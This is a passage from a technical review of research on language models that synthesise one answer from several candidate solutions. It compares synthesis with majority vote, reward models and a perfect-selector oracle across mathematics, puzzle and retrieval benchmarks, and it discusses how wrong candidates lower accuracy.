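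A smaller experiment tested the two kinds of training separately and together, with 20,000 examples each time. On AIME 2024, synthesis scored 44.3% after training on direct solutions only, 45.0% after training on rewrites only and 51.5% after training on an equal mix. The model trained only on direct solutions wrote good candidates but was worse at synthesising from them, while the model trained only on rewrites synthesised well but wrote weaker candidates.

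It is less clear how far such training transfers. Wang and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics, yet its syntheses also beat majority vote on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, where the untrained model's syntheses had done worse than majority vote. But when they gave their model's candidates to Synthesizer-8B, which had been trained on candidates from a much weaker solver, it averaged 69.6% on the mathematics benchmarks, slightly below majority vote.

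### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains the synthesiser without example answers to imitate. For each training prompt, the synthesiser writes several answers, and a program checks them against the answer key. Training then makes the synthesiser more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average.

Qi and colleagues trained their Sample Set Aggregator this way on 17,400 sets of candidates from Qwen 2.5 7B. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer in the required format and 0 for anything else. They prompt the model to "identify one correct answer from the proposed candidates", so the method is close to selection, although the model can still give a new answer.

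With five candidates per question, the 3B version averaged 56.1% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for majority vote, 53.0% for the best reward model and 59.7% for the oracle. On the MATH benchmark, the 3B version scored 76.8%, close to the oracle's 78.0%. Two of the other benchmarks are very small, and its 13.3% on AIME 2024 means it solved four of 30 problems. With candidates from Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family, the 3B version scored 42.0%, below the reward model's 43.4%.

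*The Majority is not always right* also uses reinforcement learning, but explicitly instructs the model to correct and combine the candidates. Zhao and colleagues trained AggLM, a synthesiser based on Qwen3-1.7B, on about 40,000 problems. For each problem they sampled 128 solutions and divided them into 16 sets of eight. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

The choice of training sets made a large difference. Zhao and colleagues call a set of candidates hard if its most common answer is wrong, and easy otherwise. The unfiltered data had 2.7 easy sets for every hard one, and a model can do well on easy sets by following the majority. With only hard sets, the model succeeds so rarely that it gets little reward to learn from. The researchers therefore kept every hard set and added half as many easy ones. This mixture gave 70.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 64.2% for hard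 sets alone and 66.2% for all the data. Adding just one easy set for every 20 hard ones gave 68.9%.

The table shows results with eight candidates per question, including results on questions from HMMT, another mathematics competition. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Source of candidates | Test | One candidate | Majority vote | Untrained synthesiser | AggLM | Oracle |
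|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 67.9% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | HMMT 2024 | 22.5% | 29.0% | 29.5% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 32.1% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | AIME 2024 | 74.2% | 81.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% | 85.6% |
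| Qwen3-8B, thinking | HMMT 2024 | 41.6% | 44.6% | 48.6% | 53.0% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, not thinking | AIME 2024 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 30.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, not thinking | HMMT 2024 | 6.3% | 8.8% | 16.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |

AggLM beat majority vote in every row. When its own base model wrote the candidates in thinking mode, AggLM closed 27% to 57% of the gap between majority vote and the oracle. Extra training on mathematics doesn't explain this, because when Zhao and colleagues trained the candidate-writing model on the same problems, its single-answer accuracy rose by at most 4.7 points and fell slightly on AIME 2024.

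AggLM's advantage over majority vote doesn't come from extra computation either. Synthesising an answer took about a third as many tokens as generating a new solution, and AggLM with eight candidates beat majority vote with 16 on three of the four competitions.

### Sets with one correct candidate or none

Zhang and colleagues grouped the 500 problems in MATH-500 by how many of Llama 3 8B's five candidate answers were correct, then counted how many problems each method got right in each group.

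| Method | 0 correct | 1 correct | 2 correct | 3 correct | 4 correct | 5 correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 17 | 37 | 36 | 32 | 40 | 162 |
| General reward model | 0 | 36 | 35 | 22 | 31 | 40 | 164 |
| Reward model trained on the same task | 0 | 36 | 37 | 28 | 30 | 40 | 171 |
| Synthesizer-8B | 9 | 33 | 38 | 36 | 32 | 40 | 188 |

Majority vote often misses a correct answer that appears only once. The reward models find more of those but sometimes reject an answer that three of the five candidates agree on. Synthesizer-8B did nearly as well as the reward models when only one candidate was correct, and as well as majority vote when most candidates were correct. Of its 26 extra correct answers over majority vote, 17 came from sets that contained a correct candidate, so a better selector could have found them too. The other nine required an answer that no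 candidate gave.

If the candidates were about as accurate as a single answer in the main test (24.2%), roughly 260 to 300 of the 500 sets were all-wrong, so the nine rescued answers give a recovery rate of about 3%. On the same assumption, the oracle would have solved between 200 and 240 problems, more than Synthesizer-8B's 188. The nine are 1.8% of all the questions, close to the 1% that *Compute as Teacher* measured.

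Wang and colleagues report that when all four candidates were wrong, their trained model still gave the right answer 5.9% of the time on AIME 2024, 3.4% on MATH-500 and 9.0% on problems from the AMC, an easier competition than AIME. When exactly one candidate was correct on AIME 2024, the model gave the right answer 60.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for majority vote.

That is a large improvement over voting, but the synthesiser still failed on two in five of the questions that an oracle would have got right from a single correct candidate. If every candidate were wrong in a quarter of all sets, recovering the right answer in 5.9% of those sets would offset errors on only 2% of the others. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with AggLM. Its advantage over majority vote was greatest when the most common answer had few votes, and it disappeared when most candidates agreed.

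Synthesis beat the oracle in two of these comparisons, both with a weak set of candidates. With only two candidates per question on AIME 2024, Wang and colleagues' model scored 63.2% and the oracle 62.5%, a difference of about seven answers out of 960 (32 runs over 30 problems). A third independent attempt could have correctly answered at least that many of the questions both candidates got wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' test on HMMT 2024 with non-thinking candidates, both AggLM and its untrained version beat an oracle that scored only 16.1%.

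### Repeated rounds of synthesis

A single synthesis can use only as many candidates as fit in one prompt. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, get round this limit by synthesising from small groups many times over:

1. The model answers the question N times. These answers form the first population.
2. For each place in the next population, the procedure draws K different answers at random from the current one.
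3. The model reads each group of K answers and writes an improved answer.
4. The N new answers replace the old population, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for T rounds.
5. The procedure returns one answer from the final population at random.

In their main experiments, N is 16, K is 4 and T is 10. Suppose that only one of the first 16 answers is correct. Each group of four has a one in four chance of including it, so on average four of the 16 groups do. If the synthesiser gives the right answer in 60% of those groups, the next population contains 2.4 correct answers on average, and the right answer tends to spread. If that rate were below 25%, the right answer would tend to die out. Larger groups spread a correct answer faster because more of them include it.

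Venkatraman and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model. Majority vote and the full procedure each used 160 answers per question, while the single round of synthesis used only four candidates.

| Benchmark | One answer | Majority vote | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9% | 68.3% | 56.5% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.6% |
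| Reasoning Gym, games | 53.9% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| Reasoning Gym, cognition and abstract puzzles | 42.3% | 46.1% | 48.6% | 52.0% |
| SuperGPQA, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 41.9% | 48.2% | 45.9% | 47.4% |

Ten rounds of synthesis beat majority voting on every benchmark except SuperGPQA. Venkatraman and colleagues attribute that exception to the multiple-choice format, which suits voting. The largest improvement came from increasing the group size from one answer to two, which turns self-revision into synthesis. Groups of more than three added little on most tasks.

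The rounds mostly spread correct answers that the population already contained. On the two mathematics competitions, coverage (the share of questions with at least one correct answer in the population) stayed roughly constant, while average accuracy rose towards it. This suggests that later rounds seldom solved a problem that the whole first population had missed, although a few such successes could have been offset by losses on other problems. On programming problems, coverage fell by 6% to 8%, so the population lost all its correct answers to some problems.

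Venkatraman and colleagues describe the population's coverage as an upper bound on accuracy. That fits their results, though it isn't a strict limit. It is also a lenient benchmark for synthesis, because an oracle with the same budget could choose from 160 independent answers, whose coverage would be at least as high as that of the first 16.

A larger population has higher coverage and therefore more room to improve, but good answers take longer to spread through it. After ten rounds with groups of four, the largest populations did slightly worse than medium-sized ones on AIME 2025 and the games.

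Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model worse at synthesising an answer from several candidates. Venkatraman and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B only to answer questions directly. They trained another copy both on direct questions and on prompts that contained four candidates, which they call aggregation-aware reinforcement learning. They then tested both copies on five benchmarks, using ten rounds of synthesis. The copy trained only on direct questions did worse than the original model on four benchmarks. The aggregation-aware copy beat that copy on all five, and clearly beat the original model on all but AIME 2025. It also improved on programming problems, although its training data contained none.

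### A judge that can choose or rewrite

Recursive Self-Aggregation also raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. The improvement combines finding a correct answer among the candidates with writing a new one. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system in which the two can be counted separately.

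The system makes up to 29 attempts at each grid with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts work from text, some from images and some by writing a program. Three GPT-5.2 judges then read every attempt with its reasoning. Like GenSelect, the selector that thinks at length before it chooses, the judges compare whole solutions, not just final answers, but they can also propose a grid that no attempt produced. Each judge gives two points to one grid and one point to another, and the system submits the two grids with the most points as its two permitted guesses.

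| Method | Correct grids out of 167 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, two most common grids | 120 |
| Judges restricted to existing grids | 127 |
| Judges allowed to write new grids | 128 |
| Oracle over all attempts | 144 |

Having judges read the reasoning gained seven test grids over majority vote, and synthesis gained one more. Some of the 120 tasks have two or three test grids, so these are not counts of whole tasks. In all seven cases the judges chose a correct answer that was not among the most popular. In one of them, 12 attempts gave one wrong grid, eight gave another, and only one attempt was right. The judges saw that the attempts agreed on the main rule and differed only on what happens at the edge of the grid, so they used their two guesses to cover both possibilities.

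The one rescued grid came from a puzzle in which arrows show how to recolour neighbouring rooms. According to Land, some attempts had identified the rooms correctly and others had understood the arrows, but none had got every step right. The judges proposed new grids 17 times and gained only this one answer. They had to write out each new grid directly, without a program to check it, so mistakes were possible.

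The system solved one of the 23 grids for which every attempt was wrong and failed on 17 of the 144 for which at least one attempt was correct, so it solved 16 fewer grids than the oracle. The oracle has an advantage because it gets credit if any of up to 29 attempts is correct, while the system has two guesses.

In some of the losses, the judges sided with the majority. One puzzle's examples showed water flowing downwards, and its test grid added walls that block the flow. Most attempts ignored the walls, and the judges dismissed as outliers the few that handled them.

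These figures come from a single run that cost about $2,400. Land reports that synthesis contributed more in other runs during development, so the gain of one grid is a rough estimate. But the comparison between selection and synthesis is unusually well controlled, because both used the same attempts and judges.

### Using the candidates or solving the problem again

When a synthesiser outscores a selector given the same candidates, the gain over that selector is real. The gains over majority vote are fairly consistent across these studies, and trained synthesisers usually beat reward models too. But the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the candidates helped.

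The non-thinking candidates probably lowered AggLM's scores in some of these tests. On HMMT 2024, AggLM beat the oracle by scoring 17.0% with these candidates, but its base model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 22.5% when it reasoned through the same problems without them. On AIME 2024, AggLM scored 30.0% with the non-thinking candidates, while the base model alone scored 50.9%.

Zhang and colleagues' results contain an even larger drop. Llama 3.1 70B solved 66.6% of MATH-500 in a single attempt. It scored only 38.8% as an untrained synthesiser reading five candidates from the much weaker Llama 3 8B. That was still the best result of any method on those candidates, and 6.4 points above majority vote. The larger model did far better without the candidates, which would be missed if synthesis were compared only with selectors. Part of the drop may come from answers in an unexpected format, since the scoring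 required an exact match.

Candidates clearly help when they come from a stronger model. AggLM scored 53.0% on HMMT 2024 when it read solutions from Qwen3-8B, compared with 22.5% for its base model alone and 41.6% for a single Qwen3-8B solution. Qi and colleagues' smallest aggregator, with half a billion parameters, averaged 54.7% over their five benchmarks using candidates from a 7B model. A model that small probably could not solve that many of the problems alone. These gains show that a synthesiser can recognise and use correct work, but they are little evidence of how it performs when every candidate is wrong, because such cases make up only part of each average.

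Individual examples of recovery are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues print one in which AggLM found the area of a triangular region after reading eight wrong solutions, and they describe it as combining useful strategies from the candidates. The printed reasoning reaches the correct answer, 510, but then treats it as doubtful because the candidates gave 15, 28 and 508. It raises 508 as an alternative before settling on 510, with the caveat "but I'm not sure". The candidates may have supplied the method, but their wrong answers also nearly led the model to abandon the correct one.

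Wang and colleagues' model used 24% to 33% fewer tokens to synthesise an answer than to solve a question directly. They attribute the reduction to useful information in correct candidates, which fits the sets that contain a correct candidate, because the model has a finished solution to follow. The reduction doesn't show whether wrong candidates also help. Testing that requires a fresh-solve control, in which the same model retries the questions whose candidates were all wrong, without seeing any candidates.

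## Experiments that isolate what the candidates add

As the print-shop problem showed, a synthesiser can reach a correct answer by picking a correct candidate, by combining sound steps from several flawed ones, or by solving the problem afresh. Its accuracy alone doesn't show which it did. The difference matters because only combining steps requires a synthesiser. A good selector can also pick a correct candidate, and drawing one more sample is also a fresh attempt at the problem.

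When every candidate is wrong, a correct answer cannot have been picked from them, but the model could have recombined parts of them or solved the question afresh. Wang and colleagues compared their model's 5.9% recovery rate on AIME 2024 only with voting and reward models, which always score zero on such sets. The fresh-solve control compares the model's accuracy with and without the candidates, and the difference measures their net effect. A difference of zero could still mean that the candidates help on some questions and mislead on others.

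When a synthesised answer is correct, the model usually seems to have picked it from the candidates. Qi and colleagues analysed the errors of their Sample Set Aggregator and found that the vast majority of its correct answers were copied from a correct candidate. They also checked by hand the cases in which the model seemed to reach a correct answer from candidates that were all wrong. In most of these, the scoring program had failed to read an answer because of its format, so the model probably hadn't recovered from an all-wrong set. Small scoring faults can account for much of a recovery rate of only a few per cent.

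*Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) reports even less recovery. Its method compares three solutions step by step, finds where they disagree and has the model write a new solution. With a Qwen model, it corrected 60 of the 442 majority-vote errors where at least one candidate was right, but only three of the 864 where none was. With a Llama model, the figures were 34 of 651 and four of 885. When the new answer matches a candidate's, the model may still have reached it by new reasoning rather than by copying.

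### One model with and without candidates

Farmanfarmaian ran the fresh-solve control on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small open model that Venkatraman and colleagues used for repeated synthesis. The questions were the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and the 30 of HMMT 2025. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model writes 24 solutions to each problem, and a program checks them against the answer key.
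2. The program cuts each solution off after its first final answer and shows that answer in a heading above it.
3. For each problem, the program builds sets of four solutions with no correct candidate, exactly one, or at least two, as far as the 24 solutions allow.
4. Five methods answer every set.

This gave 472 sets, including 220 all-wrong sets from 55 problems. The synthesiser received the problem and the four solutions. A second version received the problem and only the four final answers. The fresh solve received the problem alone. All three could write up to 16,384 tokens, while majority vote and the oracle chose among the existing answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over problems.

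| Method | No correct candidate | One correct | Two or more correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis from full candidates | 15.5% | 67.2% | 88.7% |
| Synthesis from final answers only | 18.6% | 53.9% | 71.0% |
| Fresh solve | 27.7% | 43.0% | 59.7% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 15.6% | 96.0% |
| Oracle | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When every candidate was wrong, the model did worse with the candidates than without them. Its 15.5% recovery rate is higher than most of those in the previous section, so comparing it only with selectors would have made it look like a success.

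With two or more correct candidates, synthesis beat the fresh solve by 29 points. Majority vote scored higher than synthesis and needed no further call to the model, but it did better on only 10 problems and worse on four, which is too few to settle which method is better. Synthesis had its largest lead over voting when exactly one candidate was correct, but even then it failed on about a third of the questions that the oracle would have got right.

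Farmanfarmaian compared synthesis with the fresh solve by counting how many problems favoured each method, and on all-wrong sets the two differed on only about 20 of the 55 problems. The result was barely significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0236 against a threshold of 0.025. The threshold was strict because Farmanfarmaian had added HMMT only after AIME alone was inconclusive, under a rule written beforehand. With exactly one correct candidate, synthesis led by 24 points on average, but the adjusted p-value was 0.0755, so it is unclear whether that benefit is real.

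The scoring program could also have distorted the comparison, because it took the first answer in each response and a synthesiser may mention a candidate's answer before giving its own. Farmanfarmaian therefore generated 1,416 new responses and scored each by its first answer and by its last. When every candidate was wrong, synthesis trailed the fresh solve by 11.8 points with first-answer scoring and 15.9 with last-answer scoring. When two or more candidates were correct, it led by 29.0 and 24.2 points respectively.

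One finding did not hold up under this check. With two or more correct candidates, reading the full solutions seemed to add 16.1 points over reading only the final answers, but the advantage fell to 0.8 points when the last answer was the one counted. In those sets, the model apparently gained little from seeing the candidates' reasoning as well as their answers.

### What these rates imply for the oracle

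The break-even condition from the theory section turns these rates into a comparison with a perfect selector. With a recovery rate of 0.155 and a retention rate of 0.887, it becomes

$$P_0 > \frac{1-0.887}{0.155 + (1-0.887)} \approx 0.42.$$

Synthesis would beat the oracle only if more than 42% of sets were all wrong. This threshold favours synthesis because it assumes a retention rate of 88.7%, which is the rate for sets with at least two correct candidates. If all the remaining sets had exactly one correct candidate, retention would be 67.2% and the threshold would rise to 68%.

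The recovery rate is also higher than it would be with ordinary sampling, because Farmanfarmaian deliberately constructed the all-wrong sets and gave every eligible problem equal weight. In ordinary sampling, all four candidates are wrong only 6% of the time on a problem that the model solves half the time, but 81% of the time on one that it solves 5% of the time. Most naturally occurring all-wrong sets therefore come from problems that the model can hardly solve.

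Farmanfarmaian's results by difficulty show how much this matters. The table combines the two competitions.

| Problems that supplied all-wrong sets | Number | Synthesis | Fresh solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correct solution among the 24 | 24 | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| At least one correct solution among the 24 | 31 | 22.6% | 46.0% |

On problems the model could sometimes solve, reading four wrong candidates halved its accuracy. On the other problems, the candidates made no clear difference. Synthesis succeeded on 6 of 96 sets and a fresh solve on 4. So in ordinary use, wrong candidates would probably do less harm than the 12-point average suggests, but synthesis would also recover from them less often. At a recovery rate of 6.3%, synthesis would beat the oracle only if more than about 64% of sets had no correct candidate, even if it gave the right answer on 88.7% of the rest.

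That threshold is not unrealistic for a small model on hard problems. In these two competitions, 24 of the 60 problems had no correct solution in 24 attempts, so at least 40% of ordinary sets would be all wrong. A stronger model would have fewer all-wrong sets, so it would need a much higher recovery rate.

### How wrong candidates mislead the model

Showing the model wrong candidates makes it more likely to repeat their answers. On sets where every candidate was wrong, 84.5% of the synthesiser's wrong answers on AIME and 89.2% on HMMT matched a candidate's. Much of this overlap would have occurred anyway, because the model tends to make the same mistakes each time it attempts a problem. When it solved the problems afresh, without seeing the candidates, 37.1% of its wrong answers on AIME and 50.6% on HMMT still matched a candidate's.

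To test whether the displayed answers influence the model, Farmanfarmaian moved each candidate's final answer into a separate field and left the reasoning unchanged. Putting a different wrong answer in the field made the model 6.8 percentage points more likely to give that answer (95% interval 2.3 to 11.8). Hiding the answer had no measurable effect on accuracy, but the answer usually also appeared earlier in the reasoning, so it was still in the model's input.

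Unrelated candidates also lower accuracy. Farmanfarmaian replaced the four wrong solutions with solutions of about the same length to other problems. Accuracy was 12.7%, compared with 17.3% for the real candidates and 29.1% for a fresh solve in the same run. More than half of the wrong answers (104 of 192) matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. The difference between real and unrelated candidates is within the margin of error, so much of the harm may come from the long prompt or the way it presents the task, rather than from anything specific in the wrong solutions.

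Reduced effort is another possible cause. On all-wrong sets, syntheses averaged 1,737 tokens and fresh solves averaged 8,310. In a separate test on one graphics processor, a typical synthesis took 13.9 seconds and a typical fresh solve took 55.8. The prompt told the model to work out the correct solution itself, but it seems to have done much less of this when it had solutions to read. Both methods had the same output limit but used very different amounts of it, so the experiment doesn't show which is better for the same amount of computation.

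More wrong candidates didn't help either. On AIME, the recovery rate was 25.0% with two wrong candidates, 22.2% with four and 3.7% with eight. The success rate of fresh solves also fell, from 42.0% to 22.5%, because only harder problems have eight wrong solutions to draw on. Synthesis still did worse than a fresh solve at every number of candidates.

The model can recombine candidates when the task is simple enough. Farmanfarmaian built problems whose answer is the sum of two numbers, each found in a different wrong candidate. Synthesis solved 76.7% of them. The fresh solve and the version given only final answers solved none, because they lacked the numbers. The experiment can therefore detect recombination, but it does not show how often recombination happens on real mathematics problems, where useful steps are harder to recognise.

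### Wrong drafts and stronger models

Farmanfarmaian tested one small model, but there is similar evidence on larger ones. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems either alone or with one or two wrong draft solutions. They told the models to check each draft and to write a correct solution if the draft was wrong. They kept only problems that the best open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and took the drafts from those models. The table shows accuracy averaged over four mathematics competitions, with 60 problems in all.

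| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

GPT-5 lost about three points, while the open models in the table lost 14 or more. Gemini 3 Pro lost less than GPT-5, but the paper reports identical AIME 2025 figures for it and Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps by mistake, so GPT-5 is the safer example. The comparison favours the strongest models because they read drafts by weaker models, on problems that were hard for the weaker models but not for them. The experiment did not test GPT-5 on all-wrong sets of its own candidates, which would come from problems that GPT-5 itself finds hard.

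A wrong draft can lower a model's accuracy even when the prompt says the draft's answer is incorrect. On HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-120B scored 61.0% without a draft, 48.5% with an unlabelled draft and 40.0% with a draft labelled incorrect. Nemotron-32B's score fell much less, from 80.4% without a draft to 77.1% with a labelled one. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Nemotron-32B's accuracy rose from 67.2% without a draft to 80.3% with a labelled one, possibly because a known wrong answer eliminates an option.

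Cheng and colleagues also examined how drafts shape a solution, using the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each attempt has a tree structure, so a program can compare the structures of two attempts. When models saw a wrong draft, their new attempts were closer to it in structure than the attempts they made without a draft. This remained true when the researchers told the models that the draft was wrong, and when they removed the instruction that allowed the models to reuse sound ideas.

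Training can reduce the problem. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again from scratch when it found an error in a draft, and to reuse a draft that it judged correct. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% that the original model scored without a draft. But the trained model made worse use of correct drafts, so its recovery, as defined in the break-even condition, improved while its retention fell.

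The choice of candidates also affected two other commercial models. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solve AIME problems over several rounds, passing a few solutions from each round to the next. Accuracy dropped sharply when they passed on only wrong solutions, especially for o3-mini. Passing on only correct solutions raised accuracy above the level reached with randomly chosen ones. These comparisons show how much the candidates' correctness matters, but they don't include a test where the model solves the problem again without seeing any candidates.

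Madaan and colleagues then examined four questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed. For each question, they sampled 32 first-round solutions and ran the remaining rounds 16 times. Two of the questions each had three correct solutions among the 32, and the final answer was right in 10 of 16 runs for one and three of 16 for the other. The last two questions had no correct first-round solutions, and none of their 32 final answers was right.

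### One candidate, copies and different candidates

Right candidates help and wrong ones harm, so the value of a group of candidates should depend on how good they are compared with the synthesiser working alone. Kim tested this on FRAMES and MultiHopRAG, two sets of questions that each require several facts. The synthesiser, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, saw only the candidates' final answers. Kim compared four conditions: no candidates, so that the synthesiser solved the question itself; one answer shown once, with the other slots marked empty; that same answer in every slot; and a separately generated answer in each slot, though some of these may agree.

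Kim used two groups of three candidates, one weaker and one stronger, on 200 FRAMES questions. The weaker candidates came from Solar Mini 4, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, with short outputs. The stronger candidates came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with high reasoning effort and much longer outputs.

| Candidates | None | One | One repeated | Three different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
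| Weaker group | 46.5% | 45.2% | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| Stronger group | 46.5% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 62.0% |

The overall candidate gain is the score with different candidates minus the score with none. It was −5 points for the weaker group and +15.5 for the stronger group. The synthesiser and the questions stayed the same, so the whole difference came from the better candidates. But Kim changed the candidates' models and reasoning settings together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

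Kim splits the overall gain into the value of having one candidate rather than none and the value of having different candidates rather than one. The split depends on whether the single candidate appears once or in every slot. The weaker group's diversity lowered the score by 3.7 points relative to a candidate shown once, but raised it by 2.7 points relative to a repeated candidate. These figures differ by the repetition gap, which is the score with a repeated candidate minus the score with the same candidate shown once.

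Comparing against only one baseline can therefore be misleading. On MultiHopRAG, a pair of answers from different models scored 9.3 points higher than one answer shown twice, but only 1.0 point higher than one answer shown once and 3.0 points lower than the synthesiser without any candidates. The last two differences are within the margin of error. The first comparison alone would suggest a strong case for using more than one model.

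Kim did not report an oracle score, but the counts of correct candidates imply one. In the weaker group, at least one candidate was correct on 73 of the 200 questions, so a perfect selector would have scored 36.5%. Synthesis scored 41.5%, 5 points higher, but the synthesiser scored 46.5% without the candidates. It beat the oracle because it was a stronger model than those that wrote the candidates, and reading their answers lowered its score.

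With the stronger group, synthesis scored 62.0%, while the oracle would have scored 73.0% because at least one candidate was correct on 146 questions. Better candidates raised the synthesiser's score by 20.5 points and the oracle's by 36.5. The synthesiser may not have improved much on its best source, since Gemini 3.8 Flash alone scored 61.5% on FRAMES in an earlier test with slightly different settings.

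### Sensitivity to repeated answers

The repetition gap was −6.3 points for the weaker group and +3.3 for the stronger. An exploratory breakdown suggests the sign changed because more of the stronger group's answers were correct. In the weaker group, 79% of the answers were wrong, and repeating a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 8.7 points compared with showing it once. In the stronger group, more than half of the answers were correct, and repeating a correct one raised accuracy by 5.8 points. But repeating a wrong answer from the stronger group made almost no difference, so correctness may not fully explain the change.

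On 197 questions where some candidates were right and others wrong, Kim also changed how often each answer appeared, which shifted accuracy by 8.1 points. A synthesiser that responds to how often an answer appears partly behaves like majority vote and shares its weaknesses.

Models treat repeated documents similarly. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions on disputed topics and web documents that contradicted each model's initial answer. Paraphrases of a single document, which added no new evidence, changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents. When distinct documents did change an answer, though, it took fewer of them on average. Retrieved documents aren't candidate answers, but the result suggests that a shared error would count several times even if reworded.

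### Candidates in place of the evidence

In the FRAMES comparison above, the synthesiser had no source material. Kim also tested FRAMES questions with evidence. For each question, Qwen3.8-Flash wrote three short candidate answers, each based on a different part of the evidence. The synthesiser then read the evidence, the three answers, or both.

| What the synthesiser read | FRAMES | MultiHopRAG |
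|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 65.6% | 91.0% |
| Candidate answers | 47.2% | 74.7% |
| Evidence and candidate answers | 65.7% | 80.7% |

Replacing the evidence with candidate answers lowered scores by 18 points on FRAMES and 16 on MultiHopRAG. Kim's main estimates, from runs with somewhat different settings, were 15.9 and 13.3 points. On FRAMES, the loss was about the same whether the synthesiser was given one answer, one answer repeated or three different answers. The candidates' short answers probably left out the missing facts, so no way of combining those answers could recover them.

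Restoring the evidence recovered the loss on FRAMES but only part of it on MultiHopRAG. On MultiHopRAG, adding the candidates to the evidence lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 80.7%, although the synthesiser had the evidence it needed to reject wrong answers. A synthesiser that works from sources should therefore receive the sources themselves, and a test without candidates is still needed to show that the candidates help.

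### What a test on frontier models would need

Farmanfarmaian and Kim reached similar results with different set-ups. One synthesiser was a 4B model that read its own partial solutions, and the other was a much stronger model that read only short answers from other models. Each did worse with wrong or mostly wrong candidates than with no candidates, and better with mostly correct ones. Neither experiment shows whether a frontier model can turn its own failed attempts into a correct answer.

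The hardest part of testing this is finding enough questions for which every candidate is wrong. A reasoning-trained version of Farmanfarmaian's 4B model produced all-wrong sets on only three of 30 AIME problems, and frontier models fail far less often on such competitions. Distinguishing a recovery rate of 10% from a fresh-solve rate of 5% takes about 430 all-wrong questions at conventional confidence levels. If one question in ten gives an all-wrong set, the test needs more than 4,000 questions with reliable answers.

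Those sets should come from ordinary sampling, so that their share of all questions gives $P_0$ directly and easy problems don't inflate the recovery rate. The same runs would also give the retention rate and the oracle's score. The questions should not be multiple choice, because a model could reach the right answer by eliminating options, and this would be counted as recovery.

The fresh solve needs a token limit high enough for it to finish. With the reasoning-trained model, 37 of 240 fresh solves reached the limit without giving an answer, while no synthesis did, which made synthesis look better than it was. Reporting accuracy against the tokens used would be fairer than setting a shared limit. The oracle with one more candidate would also be a useful baseline, since a fresh solve takes about as much compute as another sample.

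The synthesiser should also read complete solutions, because cutting them off at the first answer removes any later self-correction. Giving it off-topic candidates of the same length would show how much of any effect comes from the prompt's length and framing. Finally, researchers would have to read the apparent recoveries by hand, as Qi and colleagues did, to check that no candidate already had the right answer in a format the scoring program missed.

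## Results on translation, long answers and research agents

Synthesis usually beats the selectors that people can use in practice on translation, open-ended chat and research reports, often by wide margins. It beats a perfect selector less often and by smaller margins. In one translation test, it beat a perfect selector in three of ten languages. Research agents that merged eight of their own attempts scored below a perfect selector on all six benchmarks, including the two where they wrote long reports.

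### Why the best candidate may be a low ceiling

When answers receive graded scores, a synthesiser can improve more on the best candidate if the candidates have different strengths. Suppose a report should meet ten criteria, and each of eight attempts meets each criterion half the time, independently. The best attempt then meets 7.2 criteria on average, but together the eight attempts almost always cover all ten. A synthesiser that kept three quarters of this combined material and added no errors would meet about 7.5 criteria, beating a perfect selector.

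If each attempt instead meets either all ten criteria or none, the best attempt almost always has full marks, so the synthesiser can at most match it. Search questions with one short answer are close to this case. Long reports should be closer to the first case, and so should translations, since one version may get a technical term right while another handles an idiom better.

### Translation

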